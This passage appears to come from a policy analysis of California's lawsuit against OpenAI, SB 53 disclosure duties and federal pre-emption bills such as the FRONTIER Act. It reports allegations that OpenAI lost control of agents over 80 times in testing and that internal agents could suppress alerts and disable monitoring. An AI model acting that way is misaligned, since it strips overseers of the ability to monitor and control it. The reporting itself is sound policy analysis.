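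The case also shows how disclosure and legal powers can work together. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. If these allegations are accurate, the state used its legal powers to learn the scale of the problem but still did not get the details.

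Bonta also cited OpenAI's own publications against it, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to publish less, or to describe their safeguards so vaguely that nobody could prove them wrong. Casper and colleagues made a similar point about companies that avoid writing down dangers. SB 53 makes it harder to stay silent by requiring large developers to publish certain documents, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk in them. The law doesn't cover most of what companies choose to publish, and it excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

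### What could stop the next step

Congress could pre-empt state rules, which would stop California from going further. An earlier attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have pre-empted state rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

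The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, grew out of that draft. It would set federal rules for the developers of the most advanced models and bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California wants to build on SB 53 in these same areas. If courts took "new" to mean only laws passed after the Act, the bill could leave SB 53 in place but still block compulsory audits, which would keep California from moving beyond disclosure. The bill does not list shutdown orders or caps on AI that designs AI, but officials would find it hard to use either well without audits and incident reports.

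On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan outlined a different version that would act as a floor, replacing weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, the federal law would replace a state law with a 15-day deadline but not one with a 48-hour deadline. Other comparisons would be harder, because a state might have stricter audits than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law was more protective.

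Trahan has not yet published the new version's text, and Obernolte has not signed on to it. Democrats will control the House from January, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes that most bills need. President Trump, who has rejected calls for new AI regulation, could also veto the bill. The same deadlock would protect California, since a bill that set a ceiling would struggle to pass a Democratic House.

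Technology companies have a reasonable case for a single national law. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, argued that differing state rules would be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with revenues above $500 million. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to proposals for a three-year freeze on state laws.

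Even without a federal law, political pressure can stop a state from requiring disclosure. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much like SB 53. It passed a committee without dissent, but the White House then called it "unfixable", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

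Colorado moved from binding duties back towards disclosure. It had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed important safety and testing requirements.

A voluntary agreement could also make limits seem less urgent. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws Newsom was signing in the same weeks. Experiments suggest that voluntary programmes weaken support for regulation most when a whole industry joins, but the accord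 did not stop California from publishing its recommendations seven weeks later. The accord might even give states something to enforce, because if a signatory made false claims about its controls, a state attorney general could try the argument that California is now using against OpenAI.
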